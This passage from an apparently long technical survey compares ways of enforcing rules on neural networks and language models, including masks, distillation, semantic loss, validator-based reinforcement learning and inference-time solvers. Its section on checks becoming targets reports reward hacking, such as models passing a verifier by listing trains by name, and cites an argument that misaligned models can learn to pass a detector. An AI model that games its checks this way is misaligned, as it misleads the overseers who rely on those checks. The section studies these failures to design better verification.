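The two studies also removed the shield at different times. The *Snake* agents lost it only for the test, so their results show what they had learned from shielded training alone. Carr and colleagues' agents kept training for thousands of episodes while the shield was failing to protect them or was gone, and they received penalties for the mistakes it no longer blocked. They committed only 27 violations during learning, but these gave them information they would not have received under a permanent shield. The low number of violations at the end is therefore evidence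 that it helps to train agents for a period with penalties but without full protection, rather than evidence that they absorb a shield's rule while it is on.

All these agents are small and play simple games. Most of the worlds in Carr and colleagues' study are grids of a few dozen squares, and the *Snake* agent's network has only a few layers.

### Language models trained under a grammar

Comparable removal tests on large language models are hard to find. The closest recent work is *GrammarRL*, which trains Llama models with one to eight billion parameters for tasks such as translating English into written signs. The model generates several texts under a grammar mask, so all of them are valid. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each text by how probable it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. Training makes higher-scoring texts more likely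 and lower-scoring ones less likely.

Unlike Kim's method, this one computes the training loss from the model's probabilities before masking, so making a valid text more likely can, in principle, move probability away from forbidden tokens. But the method scores each valid text only relative to the average of the other valid texts, so the upward and downward pushes add up to zero. At the first token, where every text starts from the same point, the direct pushes on the forbidden tokens therefore cancel exactly. They need not cancel at later tokens, where the texts have diverged.

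Huang and Ontañón tried a similar combination, choosing actions with the mask on but updating the agent as if there were no mask. These agents scored about as well as the ordinary masked ones, and on the smallest map they learned to cross to the other side for extra resources. But their behaviour changed much more abruptly between updates, and on the largest map they took more than twice as long to learn.

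*GrammarRL* improved results by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained models, with the grammar enforced in both cases. Those gains could come entirely from better choices among valid tokens. Measuring the allowed mass before and after training would show whether the models had also become more likely to follow the grammar on their own.

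## Using a filter's verdicts to retrain the network

Developers can also use the verdicts of a mask or filter as training data. If the training works, the network follows the rule even without the mask or filter.

### Imitating a corrected prediction

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, developed an early method of this kind. At each training step, software corrects the network's current prediction according to the rule and trains the network to imitate the result. The corrected prediction is called the teacher, the network is the student, and the process is known as distillation. For an input x, the teacher gives the answer y a probability of

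q(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(−Cλ(1 − r(x, y))) / Z(x).

Here p is the student's probability for the answer y, and r is the rule's truth value, from 0 to 1, if the answer is y. λ is the developer's confidence in the rule, C sets how much rules count overall, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is the exact solution to a trade-off between satisfying the rule and staying close to the student's prediction.

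One task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The rule was that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the same sentiment as B. If the network gives B alone a probability b of being positive, the rule's truth value is (1 + b)/2 when the whole sentence is classified as positive and (2 − b)/2 when it is classified as negative.

Take the sentence "The plot is clever, but the film drags". Suppose the network gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.7 of being positive, but gives the second half only 0.2. The rule's truth value is then 0.6 for "positive" and 0.9 for "negative". With the paper's settings of C = 6 and λ = 1, the two answers get these weights:

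- positive: 0.7 × e^(−2.4) = 0.064
- negative: 0.3 × e^(−0.6) = 0.165

After rescaling, the teacher gives "positive" a probability of 0.28, so the rule has reversed the verdict.

The student learns from the true label as well as the teacher. The teacher's share of the loss starts at zero and grows, because a teacher built from an untrained network is unreliable. With a share of 0.4 and the label "negative", the student's target for "positive" is 0.4 × 0.28, or 0.11. If the label were "positive", the target would be 0.71, so the rule would almost cancel the label's effect on a student already at 0.7.

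For a rule without exceptions, λ is infinite and the teacher assigns forbidden answers zero probability, as a mask does. Training the network to imitate this teacher gives the same gradient as the semantic loss. In the earlier example, the network gave three tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the third was forbidden. The teacher's probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting them from the network's gives −0.2, −0.2 and +0.4, which is the part of the gradient that masked training leaves out.

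Hu and colleagues reported that accuracy on one set of reviews rose from 87.2% to 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. The gap between the two was much wider for tagging names in text, where the F1 score rose from 89.55 to only 89.93 for the student and 91.18 for the teacher. Some of the tagging rules concern neighbouring words, such as the rule that a tag for the middle of an organisation's name cannot follow a tag for the start of a person's name. The student predicted each tag largely independently, so it could not easily apply such a rule by itself.

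*Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018) repeated the experiment from 100 random starting points, averaged the results, and found that even the student's gain on reviews was mostly luck.

| Version | All sentences correct | "A but B" sentences correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Student | 87.97% | 82.17% |
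| Original network, corrected at inference | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Student, corrected at inference | 88.77% | 89.13% |

Correcting the original network at inference added 9.3 points on the sentences the rule covers, while distilling the rule into the weights added only 1.9. Krishna and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network and its corrected version. It was 0.27 for the original network and 0.26 for the student, so distillation barely brought the network closer to the rule. A network that used ELMo, word representations from a language model trained on a large amount of text, had a divergence of 0.13 without distillation, so it seems to have learned much of the rule from ordinary language.

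### Fine-tuning on outputs that pass

Building a teacher this way is easy when there are only two possible answers, but a language model can produce far too many texts to reweight them all. Developers can instead generate a batch of texts, discard those that fail the check and fine-tune the model on the rest. As with rejection sampling, the texts that pass follow the model's distribution, conditioned on the rule, so fine-tuning on them approximately trains the model to imitate the hard-rule teacher.

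*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this as supervised learning weighted by reward, and lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as examples. It notes that leaving out the failures makes training stable because the loss is then bounded, but the model learns nothing directly from its mistakes.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested the approach on arithmetic puzzles with a single whole-number answer. A 4-billion-parameter model generated 192 solutions to each of 100 puzzles, and a program kept the correct ones. Most of the 7,961 solutions kept were for easy puzzles. Only 595 were for hard puzzles, although about a third of the puzzles were hard.

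Across three selections of puzzles, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of randomly sampled solutions from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. The share with a clearly marked answer rose from 77% to between 82% and 85%. However, when the model always chose its most likely next token, its accuracy hardly changed, going from 67.3% to between 65.9% and 69.6%. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model more consistent and more likely to mark its answers clearly, but not much better at solving the puzzles.

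### Using a validator as the reward

Reinforcement learning uses failures as well. In GRPO, the version Chaudhry tested, the model writes eight solutions to a puzzle and the program gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Each solution's score, before rescaling, is its reward minus the group's average. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

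On a set of 73 puzzles that the original model sometimes solved, reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 77.8%, compared with 66.9% for fine-tuning on correct solutions. Three rounds of fine-tuning, each using new solutions from the latest model, raised accuracy to 70.1%. These results come from one model and one kind of puzzle.

Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, which is a change in disposition in the sense used here. It did not raise the share of problems the model could solve given 64 attempts at each, which was already 98% for the original model on a sample of test problems.

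What the model learns depends closely on what the program checks. When Chaudhry rewarded any solution that stated a final answer, right or wrong, 99% of solutions did so. But the model's accuracy when always choosing the most likely token fell to 63.7%, below the original model's.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a format validator to compute the reward on a larger scale in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*. Their models had to write JSON that matched a schema, a description of the required fields and the values each may hold. The team collected about 40,000 schemas and reserved some for testing.

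A pass-or-fail reward gives little guidance here, because one missing bracket makes a long text fail. The validator therefore gives partial credit for the proportion of correct tokens. If the text cannot be parsed, it splits the text at the error and checks the remainder separately. The models also learned to write comments about the structure as they went, which the validator ignored. In a short trial with the 3-billion-parameter model, a pass-or-fail reward raised the share of valid outputs from 28.51% to 31.15%. Adding partial credit raised it to 35.59%, and adding comments instead of partial credit raised it to 44.89%.

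The table shows the share of valid outputs after full training.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 36.45% | 60.59% | 79.67% |
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | 28.51% | 56.48% | 72.50% |

Lu and colleagues let the models write freely and validated the text afterwards, so the table works as a removal test. It provides much stronger evidence than the distillation results do that an external check can change how a network behaves without the check. But a fifth of the larger model's outputs were invalid, so a program that reads them would still need a mask or filter.

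A model can also be trained on pairs of outputs, one that passed the filter and one that failed, so that it learns to prefer the first. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compared this with reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and code to check instructions such as including a keyword a set number of times. The starting model scored 81.1% on a standard test of such instructions. Training on pairs lowered the score to 79.67%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 89.65%. The pairs came from other models' outputs, which mostly passed only on easy prompts, so the pairs may have contained little about the mistakes this model needed to correct.

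### Reinforcement learning under a grammar

In *GrammarRL*, the model writes its candidates under a grammar mask, so there are no failed outputs to learn from. The reward comes instead from a frozen copy of the original model. For each input, the model writes three texts by random sampling and one by beam search, which extends several promising partial texts at once. Each text's score is its reward minus the average reward of the other three, so a text with a reward of −1 scores +1.33 when the others average −2.33.

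The rewards and the updates both use unmasked probabilities, because a mask hides how unlikely the model's output was. In one example, a model translating English into written signs began with "THE", which had a probability of 0.82. The grammar then forced it to finish the sign "THEREFORE-DESC" with tokens that had almost no probability before masking. After masking, each forced token has a probability of 1, so only the unmasked probabilities give the mistake a very low score.

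The updates can also change the probabilities of forbidden tokens, but the reward does not favour valid texts over invalid ones. A small extra penalty discourages the model from giving its candidates more probability than the original model did. Because all the candidates are valid, this penalty slightly opposes any increase in allowed mass.

The three tasks were translation into signs, sorting scientific abstracts into a hierarchy of subjects, and finding names in text. Scores rose by an average of 9.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows each score before and after training.

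| Task | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 34.2 → 57.0 | 62.8 → 68.6 | 61.1 → 75.4 |
| Abstracts | 38.4 → 39.4 | 44.2 → 49.2 | 47.8 → 56.0 |
| Names | 43.5 → 57.8 | 68.1 → 81.2 | 75.2 → 78.7 |

Training did not always beat a more thorough search. On names, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 with beam search.

*GrammarRL* reports no test without the grammar, so it is unknown whether the models became more likely to follow it on their own. A developer who changes the grammar also has to repeat the training, whereas a mask needs only the new grammar.

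### When the check becomes the target

Once a network has trained on a check, passing that check is weaker evidence that the network does what its developers intended. If 10% of a network's outputs are harmful and the earlier judge, with 5% errors of each kind, filters them, about 0.6% of the outputs that pass are harmful. If fine-tuning on the passed outputs worked perfectly, the new network would produce 0.6% harmful outputs without any judge. But these would all be outputs that the judge misses, so turning it back on would remove none of them.

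Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it maximises the probability that the checker accepts an output, whether or not the output is correct (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026). Suppose 60% of a model's outputs are correct and another 5% are wrong but accepted. If training raises acceptance from 65% to 95%, the share of correct outputs could be 90% or still 60%.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues observed this with logical rules in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026). Their models received descriptions of trains and had to work out a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule gave every train in the puzzle the right direction, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name without finding a rule.

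A second check catches answers that list trains by name instead of stating a rule. It renames the trains and tests the same answer again, so only a real rule still works. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with one of the checks as its reward. For the copy trained on the first check, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. For the copy trained on the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero. That is a good result, but the stricter check was now a training target too, so finding any loophole in it would require a third check.

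A fully accurate checker can also cover too little. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model to follow checkable instructions, its score on those instructions rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt was about how a flower shop should set its prices, and the answer had to include certain keywords. The model kept repeating the keywords and never answered the question. Adding a second reward for general quality brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6 but lowered the instruction-following score to 86.1%.

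The usual remedy is to keep one check out of training. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates why with a test that 90% of good models pass and 90% of bad ones fail. If one model in ten is good, nine good models and nine bad ones pass out of every 100. If a developer discards each model that fails and trains another from scratch, the first to pass has a 50% chance of being good. The post argues that if the developer instead trains a model to pass, the chance is probably still about 10%, because bad models can learn to pass without becoming good.

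The 10% depends on the post's assumption that the test is easy to get around. A correct JSON validator is different because any text that passes is valid JSON, however the model learned to write it. Training on the validator only makes a pass weaker evidence of other qualities, such as whether the fields contain the right information. Real validators have bugs, though. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that realistic errors in checkers for mathematics, code and JSON tool calls led to outputs that earned high rewards but were often wrong. It recommends testing a checker with many unusual inputs before training begins, so that bugs can be found before the model learns to exploit them.

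## Penalties and enforced inference compared

Most of the studies so far tested one method at a time. A few applied the same rule both as a penalty in training and as a restriction on the output, then compared the two methods on accuracy and compliance (how often the output obeys the rule).

### How a penalty can raise the error

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, worked out the theory for classifiers that give each input one label. The risk R(f) of a model f is the average probability it gives to wrong labels. Its violation V(f) is the average probability it gives to labels the rule forbids. Training with a penalty of weight ρ looks for the model that minimises

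R(f) + ρV(f).

The winning model's violation is at most 1/ρ above the lowest that any candidate can reach, so a heavier penalty (a larger ρ) leaves fewer candidates. That helps because a smaller set is less likely to contain a model that fits the training examples by luck and fails on new ones.

The drawback is bias. Let f₀ be the candidate with the lowest risk, f∞ the one with the lowest violation, and fρ the one that training picks. Since fρ has the lowest total, R(fρ) + ρV(fρ) is at most R(f₀) + ρV(f₀). V(fρ) also cannot be lower than V(f∞), so

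R(fρ) ≤ R(f₀) + ρ(V(f₀) − V(f∞)).

If the most accurate model is also the most compliant, the last term is zero and the penalty does no harm. Otherwise the penalty can do harm, as in this made-up example with one input and two candidate models.

| | Right label | Wrong but permitted label | Forbidden label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Model 2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Model 1 has a risk of 0.40 and a violation of 0.30, while Model 2 has a risk of 0.45 and a violation of 0.05. Training minimizes the risk plus ρ times the violation. With ρ = 0.1, the totals are 0.43 and 0.455, so training selects Model 1. With ρ = 1, they are 0.70 and 0.50, so it selects Model 2, which is less accurate. The risk rises by 0.05, well within the bound of 0.25. At ρ = 0.2 the models tie, and the bound is exactly 0.05, the difference in their risks.

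A mask, which removes the forbidden label and rescales the remaining probabilities, raises the probability of the right label from 0.60 to 0.86 in Model 1, but only from 0.55 to 0.58 in Model 2, which had little forbidden probability to redistribute. A developer who trained with ρ = 1 and then added a mask would therefore end up with 0.58, slightly worse than Model 1 with no rule. Real training chooses among far more than two models, so the conflict will usually be milder.

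### When enforcement helps

Many rules have exceptions. Wang and colleagues write V_ora for the share of cases in which the true label breaks the rule. They also allow partial enforcement by subtracting a number μ from the raw score of every forbidden label, which is equivalent to a mask when μ is infinite.

They proved that some strength of enforcement lowers a model's ordinary classification loss if and only if V(f) is greater than V_ora, so the model has to break the rule more than the true data do. The improvement is at least

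V(f)(1 − e^(−μ)) − μV_ora.

Suppose a model's violation is 0.30 and 5% of true labels break the rule. The guaranteed improvement is 0.14 at μ = 1, peaks at 0.16 near μ = 1.8 and disappears by μ = 6. A full mask would give the right label zero probability for every exception. If the rule has no exceptions, a full mask is the best choice, and the improvement equals the model's average semantic loss. Developers with labelled data can estimate V_ora before choosing, from the share of labels that break the rule.

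If the mask is on during training and the rule has no exceptions, training minimises the ordinary loss minus the semantic loss, as it does with a semantic probabilistic layer. A penalty adds the semantic loss instead. In the example, the masked loss is 0.511 − 0.357 = 0.154 for Model 1 and 0.598 − 0.051 = 0.547 for Model 2. Wang and colleagues conclude that masked training encourages violations, the opposite of a penalty. Of two models with the same ordinary loss, the one that violates the rule more does have the lower masked loss, but masked training does not push the scores of forbidden labels up or down.

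The two methods can still work together. If training uses both and the rule has no exceptions, a full mask gives a lower loss than ordinary training does without one, whatever the value of ρ. However, the penalty then does nothing, because no masked model violates the rule. With partial enforcement the penalty has some effect, but ρ must stay below

(semantic loss before enforcement − μV_ora) / (semantic loss after enforcement) − 1

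to guarantee an improvement. For Model 1 with μ = 1 and no exceptions, the limit is 0.357/0.146 − 1, or about 1.4.

If a rule has exceptions, training with a heavy penalty may push the model's violation below V_ora, and adding enforcement afterward then cannot lower the loss. This is certain once ρ reaches 1/(V_ora − V(f∞)). If the rule has 5% exceptions and some candidate model never breaks it, this threshold is 20.

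### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

In *GLUECons*, Rajaby Faghihi, Nafar and colleagues (2023) tested both approaches on nine tasks. One of their penalties estimates the semantic loss from randomly sampled outputs. Another uses fuzzy logic and adjusts its weight during training. To enforce the rules at inference, they used a solver that finds the highest-scoring combination of outputs that satisfies every rule.

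The table covers the eight tasks with a trained network. Scores are accuracy or F1, in per cent. The last column gives the share of constraints that the network's outputs violated without a solver, before and after training with the sampled penalty.

| Task | No rule | Sampled penalty | Solver | Both | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.23 | 93.06 | 94.47 | 93.71 | 7.17 → 9.04 |
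| Photographs with broad and narrow labels | 58.03 | 58.42 | 60.91 | 60.45 | 39.26 → 36.57 |
| Questions about cause and effect | 74.77 | 77.31 | 78.80 | 78.92 | 8.60 → 4.37 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 74.00 | 74.55 | 82.90 | 82.20 | 9.48 → 5.00 |
| Consistent beliefs about objects | 94.90 | 94.61 | 95.11 | 96.00 | 0.22 → 0.01 |
| People, organisations and their relations | 90.15 | 89.85 | 93.17 | 92.55 | 20.32 → 16.70 |
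| Marking names in text | 89.56 | 89.39 | 90.17 | 89.64 | 2.19 → 0.16 |
| Digits learned only from sums | 9.01 | 98.56 | 6.90 | not tested | 96.92 → 2.86 |

The solver beat the sampled penalty on every task except the last, where the network had no digit labels. Without the rule in training, the network's digit probabilities were uninformative, so the most probable digits with the right sum were still guesses. With the penalty, the network learned to recognize digits.

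The sampled penalty halved violations on the sentence task but raised accuracy by only half a point, while the solver raised it by nearly nine points. Both the sampled and fuzzy penalties increased violations on handwritten digits, and the fuzzy penalty also raised them from 8.60% to 11.36% on the questions about cause and effect.

Combining the solver with one of the penalties beat the solver alone on four of the seven tasks where Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues tried it. Three of the gains were less than half a point. The fourth was larger, on the belief task, where the solver and the fuzzy penalty together reached 97.58%. The combination also helped when data were scarce. With a tenth of the training examples on the sentence task, the solver alone raised accuracy from 68.65% to 76.40%, and adding the fuzzy penalty raised it to 78.75%.

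Enforcement slowed inference modestly, by 13% to 45%. It could also make up for a weaker network. On cause and effect, a network built on BERT, an early language model, scored 78.31% with the solver, while one built on its stronger successor RoBERTa scored 74.77% without it.

The ninth task was to fill in a single Sudoku grid, with no labelled examples. On a 9-by-9 grid, the solver satisfied all of the constraints, compared with 96% for the fuzzy penalty and 87% for the sampled penalty.

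Song and Lee (2024), in *An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints*, compared penalties in more detail. They left out enforced inference because they considered its formulation too different for a direct comparison. They varied the type of penalty, how training looks for violations, and how it combines the penalty with the ordinary loss. They tested 65 combinations on each of two language tasks and 40 on a third, running each combination ten times.

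On a version of the sentence task, a network without a penalty was 65.14% accurate and broke the rules 20.81% of the time. The combination with the fewest violations cut them to 1.17%, with an accuracy of 65.23%. On the task of labeling who did what in a sentence, the lowest violation rate was 5.73%, down from about 20%, and the F1 score stayed between 84 and 85. These are the best of many results, so they probably overstate the method's benefit a little. They still show that a penalty can nearly eliminate violations without improving accuracy.

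The third task was to translate artificial strings under the rule that the output must contain three times as many b's as the input. The best combination raised accuracy on individual symbols from 67.26% to 80.92% and lowered violations from 28.89% to 12.91%. But with some badly chosen combinations, outputs broke the rule about 99% of the time.

Song and Lee had the most success with a technique for resolving conflicts between the ordinary loss and the penalty. If the ordinary loss has gradient (1, 0) and the penalty has gradient (−1, 2), the two gradients pull the first weight in opposite directions. Removing the conflicting part of the penalty's gradient leaves (0, 2), which no longer opposes the ordinary loss. The most reliable versions adjusted either the ordinary loss's gradient or both gradients in this way.

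### The same rules as a loss and as a layer

The October 2026 benchmark in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* has 18 tasks, each with 9 to 102 yes-or-no variables. It compares networks trained without the rule, with the rule as a semantic loss with a weight of 1, and with the rule in a semantic probabilistic layer, which gives forbidden outputs zero probability. The table shows six of the tasks, with expert-written rules. The compliance columns omit the layer because its outputs always satisfied these rules.

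| Task | Obeys rule: no rule in training | Obeys rule: loss | F1: no rule in training | F1: loss | F1: layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi rankings | 6% | 88% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Sudoku | 11% | 23% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 19% | 21% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 63% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Road scenes | 65% | 81% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
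| Paths on *Warcraft* maps | 86% | 91% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 74% | 83% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The loss raised average compliance by nine points, much more than it raised average F1, but just over half of that gain came from the sushi-ranking task. Without that task, average compliance rose only from about 78% to 83%. Even on Sudoku, where the loss improved F1 most, 77% of the grids still broke the rules.

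The sushi result shows that a network can satisfy a constraint without predicting accurately. The network learned to produce valid rankings, but most of them did not match the rankings people had given.

The layer was slightly more accurate on average, but its effect varied much more. It raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.98 on a binary multiplication task. On photographs with 100 classes, it lowered F1 from 0.52 to 0.35 even though the rule was correct, so guaranteeing compliance can reduce accuracy.

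A compiled circuit can also be too large to use. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) avoids computing the probability of every permitted combination. Its layer handles one variable at a time, using rules worked out in advance to find the permitted values, and adjusts the network's probabilities so that a permitted value has the highest. Suppose a shape must be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2. With a safety margin of 0.01, the layer raises yellow to 0.405, lowers the 0.5 to 0.395 and leaves the 0.2 unchanged.

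On 30-by-30 *Warcraft* maps, this layer produced only valid paths. Exact methods ran out of time, and approximate methods produced valid paths less than 7% of the time. On Sudoku, 66% of the layer's boards were correct, compared with 25% for the best competing method that scales to large problems.

During training, the layer has the side effect of blocking the part of the gradient that distinguishes yellow from the colour it overtook. Konathala and colleagues restore this part by penalising the distance between the network's own output and the corrected one. In the example, the penalty pushes yellow up from 0.3 and the other colour down from 0.5. In this hybrid, the layer guarantees the rule while the penalty trains the network to need less correction.

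### When the rule itself is wrong

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* also tests three language models on translating descriptions of the rules into logic. With detailed descriptions, the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of the formulas permitted exactly the right combinations. With shorter descriptions, it produced 16 usable formulas, of which 9 were exactly right. The two smaller models did worse with both kinds of description.

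The faulty formulas show the effect of a mistake under each method. These examples all come from the shorter descriptions. Each arrow points from the result with the correct rule to the result with the faulty one, and compliance always refers to the correct rule.

| Task and fault | Layer: F1 | Layer: compliance | Loss: F1 | Loss: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler shape patterns: permits only 2% of the valid combinations | 0.81 → 0.45 | 100% → 100% | 0.80 → 0.70 | 70% → 35% |
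| Photographs, 10 classes: permits about 19 times too many combinations | 0.87 → 0.80 | 100% → 100% | 0.85 → 0.86 | 99% → 97% |
| Photographs, 10 classes: forbids some valid combinations, permits some invalid ones | 0.87 → 0.32 | 100% → 100% | 0.85 → 0.67 | 99% → 73% |
| Chest X-rays: same kind of fault | 0.54 → 0.00 | 100% → 65% | 0.57 → 0.48 | 97% → 2% |
| Road scenes: same kind of fault | 0.31 → 0.03 | 100% → 0% | 0.28 → 0.25 | 81% → 38% |

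A rule that permits too much does little harm, because the network can still learn from the labels to avoid the extra combinations. A rule that forbids right answers is much worse, because the layer gives those answers zero probability and training cannot change that. The layer's compliance can still be perfect, as it was for the shape patterns, because everything an over-strict rule permits is valid.

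With a semantic loss, right answers remain possible. Suppose the rule forbids the right label and the network gives that label probability p. The ordinary loss is −log p, and the semantic loss is −log(1 − p). With a weight of λ on the semantic loss, the total is lowest at

p = 1 / (1 + λ).

At the benchmark's weight of 1, the network would converge to 0.5, whereas a weight of 0.1 would give 0.91. The resulting compromise may fit neither the labels nor the rule. This probably explains why compliance on the chest X-rays dropped to 2% while F1 fell by only 0.09.

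Equivalent formulas can also give different results. On Sudoku, all three language models wrote formulas that permitted exactly the right grids when given the shorter descriptions. The layer's F1 was between 0.30 and 0.56 with these formulas, compared with 0.79 for the expert's version, while the loss scored between 0.82 and 0.89. One possible reason is that differently written formulas compile into different circuits, and the network has to learn the numbers inside the layer's circuit.

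Softening the layer can also limit the damage from a mistaken rule. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) returns to the rule that a traffic light's red and green lamps cannot both be on. If someone mistakenly adds a rule that the lamps cannot both be off, a hard layer gives zero probability to every label that requires both to be off. The soft version multiplies the probability of each forbidden combination by a small factor, so strong evidence can still outweigh a bad rule. Wang and colleagues analysed the same kind of partial enforcement.

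If a rule is correct, enforcing it at inference is better for compliance and often for accuracy, provided that the network has already learned something useful. If the rule may forbid right answers, a training penalty is safer for accuracy, though it can make compliance worse than having no rule.

Neither compliance score measures a network's disposition to satisfy constraints. On road scenes, the layer's compliance was 100% with one formula and 0% with another, so its score mostly reflects the formula. The compliance rates for the loss come from networks running without outside code, but were measured only on test examples similar to those in training.

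## Whether a trained-in rule holds on new inputs

A network trained to follow a rule may later receive inputs that cover a subject it never trained on, use different wording, or pose a harder version of the same problem.

### Facts outside the training data

*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) applies semantic loss to a language model's answers about simple facts. The model is asked a question such as "Is a daffodil a flower?", and the probability of "yes" is treated as its confidence in the statement. This gives the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" a probability of holding, as it would for a classifier with two outputs.

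Suppose the model gives "flower" a probability of 0.9 and "mortal" 0.4. The rule fails only if the first is true and the second false, so it holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. If a database already lists the daffodil as a flower, the loss can use that fact too. Only one combination is then acceptable, with both statements true, and the loss is

−log(0.9 × 0.4) = −log 0.9 − log 0.4.

This equals the ordinary loss for two statements labelled "true", so the rule supplies the missing label for "mortal". If the database lists the premise as false, the loss does not depend on the conclusion.

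The training data came from BeliefBank, a collection of facts and the implications between them. The training data covered seven subjects, including the albatross and the daffodil, and the test covered 85 others. Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, either on the 796 facts that serve as premises or on a random share of all 1,072 facts. In the table, consistency is the share of implications the model satisfies, among those whose premise it labels true. Before this training, Macaw had an F1 of 0.81 and a consistency of 0.83.

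| Training facts | F1: ordinary loss | F1: semantic loss | Consistency: ordinary loss | Consistency: semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises only | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The large gap in the first row is partly due to a weak baseline. About 90% of the facts are false, and the model with the ordinary loss learned to answer "false" to almost everything. With 5% of the facts, or about 54, semantic loss had a clear advantage, although its F1 only matched that of the original model. With 10% it was ahead only on consistency, and with 75% on neither measure. This fits the arithmetic above, since a rule that helps mainly by supplying labels would add little once the data contain most of them.

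The model trained on premises also beat ConCoRD, which scored 0.91 on both measures. ConCoRD leaves Macaw unchanged and uses a solver to revise contradictory answers at inference. Its solver relied on implications predicted by a second network, while Calanzone and colleagues trained on the correct ones, so the result doesn't show that training beats a solver given the correct implications.

Calanzone and colleagues suspect that the rules carried over because the test subjects resemble the training ones. Many are animals, and a cockerel is fairly similar to an albatross. They also trained a version of Llama 2 on the properties of six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, then asked it about 432 narrower kinds. Its F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72, so it applied much of what it had learned about each class to the members of that class.

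### The same rule in different words

Changing the wording of a prompt can affect a language model as much as changing its subject. Calanzone and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the implications and on a negation rule, which requires opposite answers to "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". The table shows how often the models' answers followed the negation rule for each pair of answer words specified in the prompt.

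| Rules used in training | true / false | yes / no | correct / incorrect | right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 43% | 45% | 5% |
| Negation | 92% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Implication | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Both | 91% | 83% | 76% | 78% |

Training alternated between two pairs of answer words, probably the first two in the table. With those words, the answers of the model trained on negation alone followed the rule almost perfectly. With the other two pairs they almost never did, and the model seems to have rejected nearly every statement. A developer who tested it only with "yes" and "no" would have concluded that it understood negation. The model trained on both rules did somewhat worse with the first two pairs but far better with the other two.

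The model trained only on implications learned the facts well, with an average F1 of 0.98, but it gave a statement and its negation the same answer about 99% of the time. Training on the implication rule did not teach it the negation rule, even though people would find the negation rule simpler.

At every depth of proof, the same model obeyed 98% of the implications in EntailmentBank, a collection of short proofs about topics such as melting ice, compared with 59% to 87% for the original Llama 2. This is weak evidence that the model can reason about new subjects, because every statement in the collection is true, so agreeing with everything earns a perfect score. With yes-or-no answers, the model answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and "no" to none. The model trained only on negation scored 99% in the same format, also without a single "no", so its score is weak evidence too.

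### Sudoku with fewer clues

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not rely on a network to follow a rule it has learned when the rule is strict, takes little compute to check and has serious consequences if broken. Their main example is Sudoku. SATNet, a 2019 network with a layer designed to learn logical rules, solved 98.3% of puzzles that had 31 to 42 digits filled in, like those in its training data. It solved 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34 digits filled in. AKOrN, a 2025 network, solved 89.5% of the second set by making 4,096 attempts at each puzzle and choosing among them.

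Kong and colleagues contrast these figures with NeurASP's rate of 100%, which it achieves because a logic solver fills in the grid according to the rules. A standard Sudoku has only one solution, so a grid that keeps the clues and obeys the rules is also correct.

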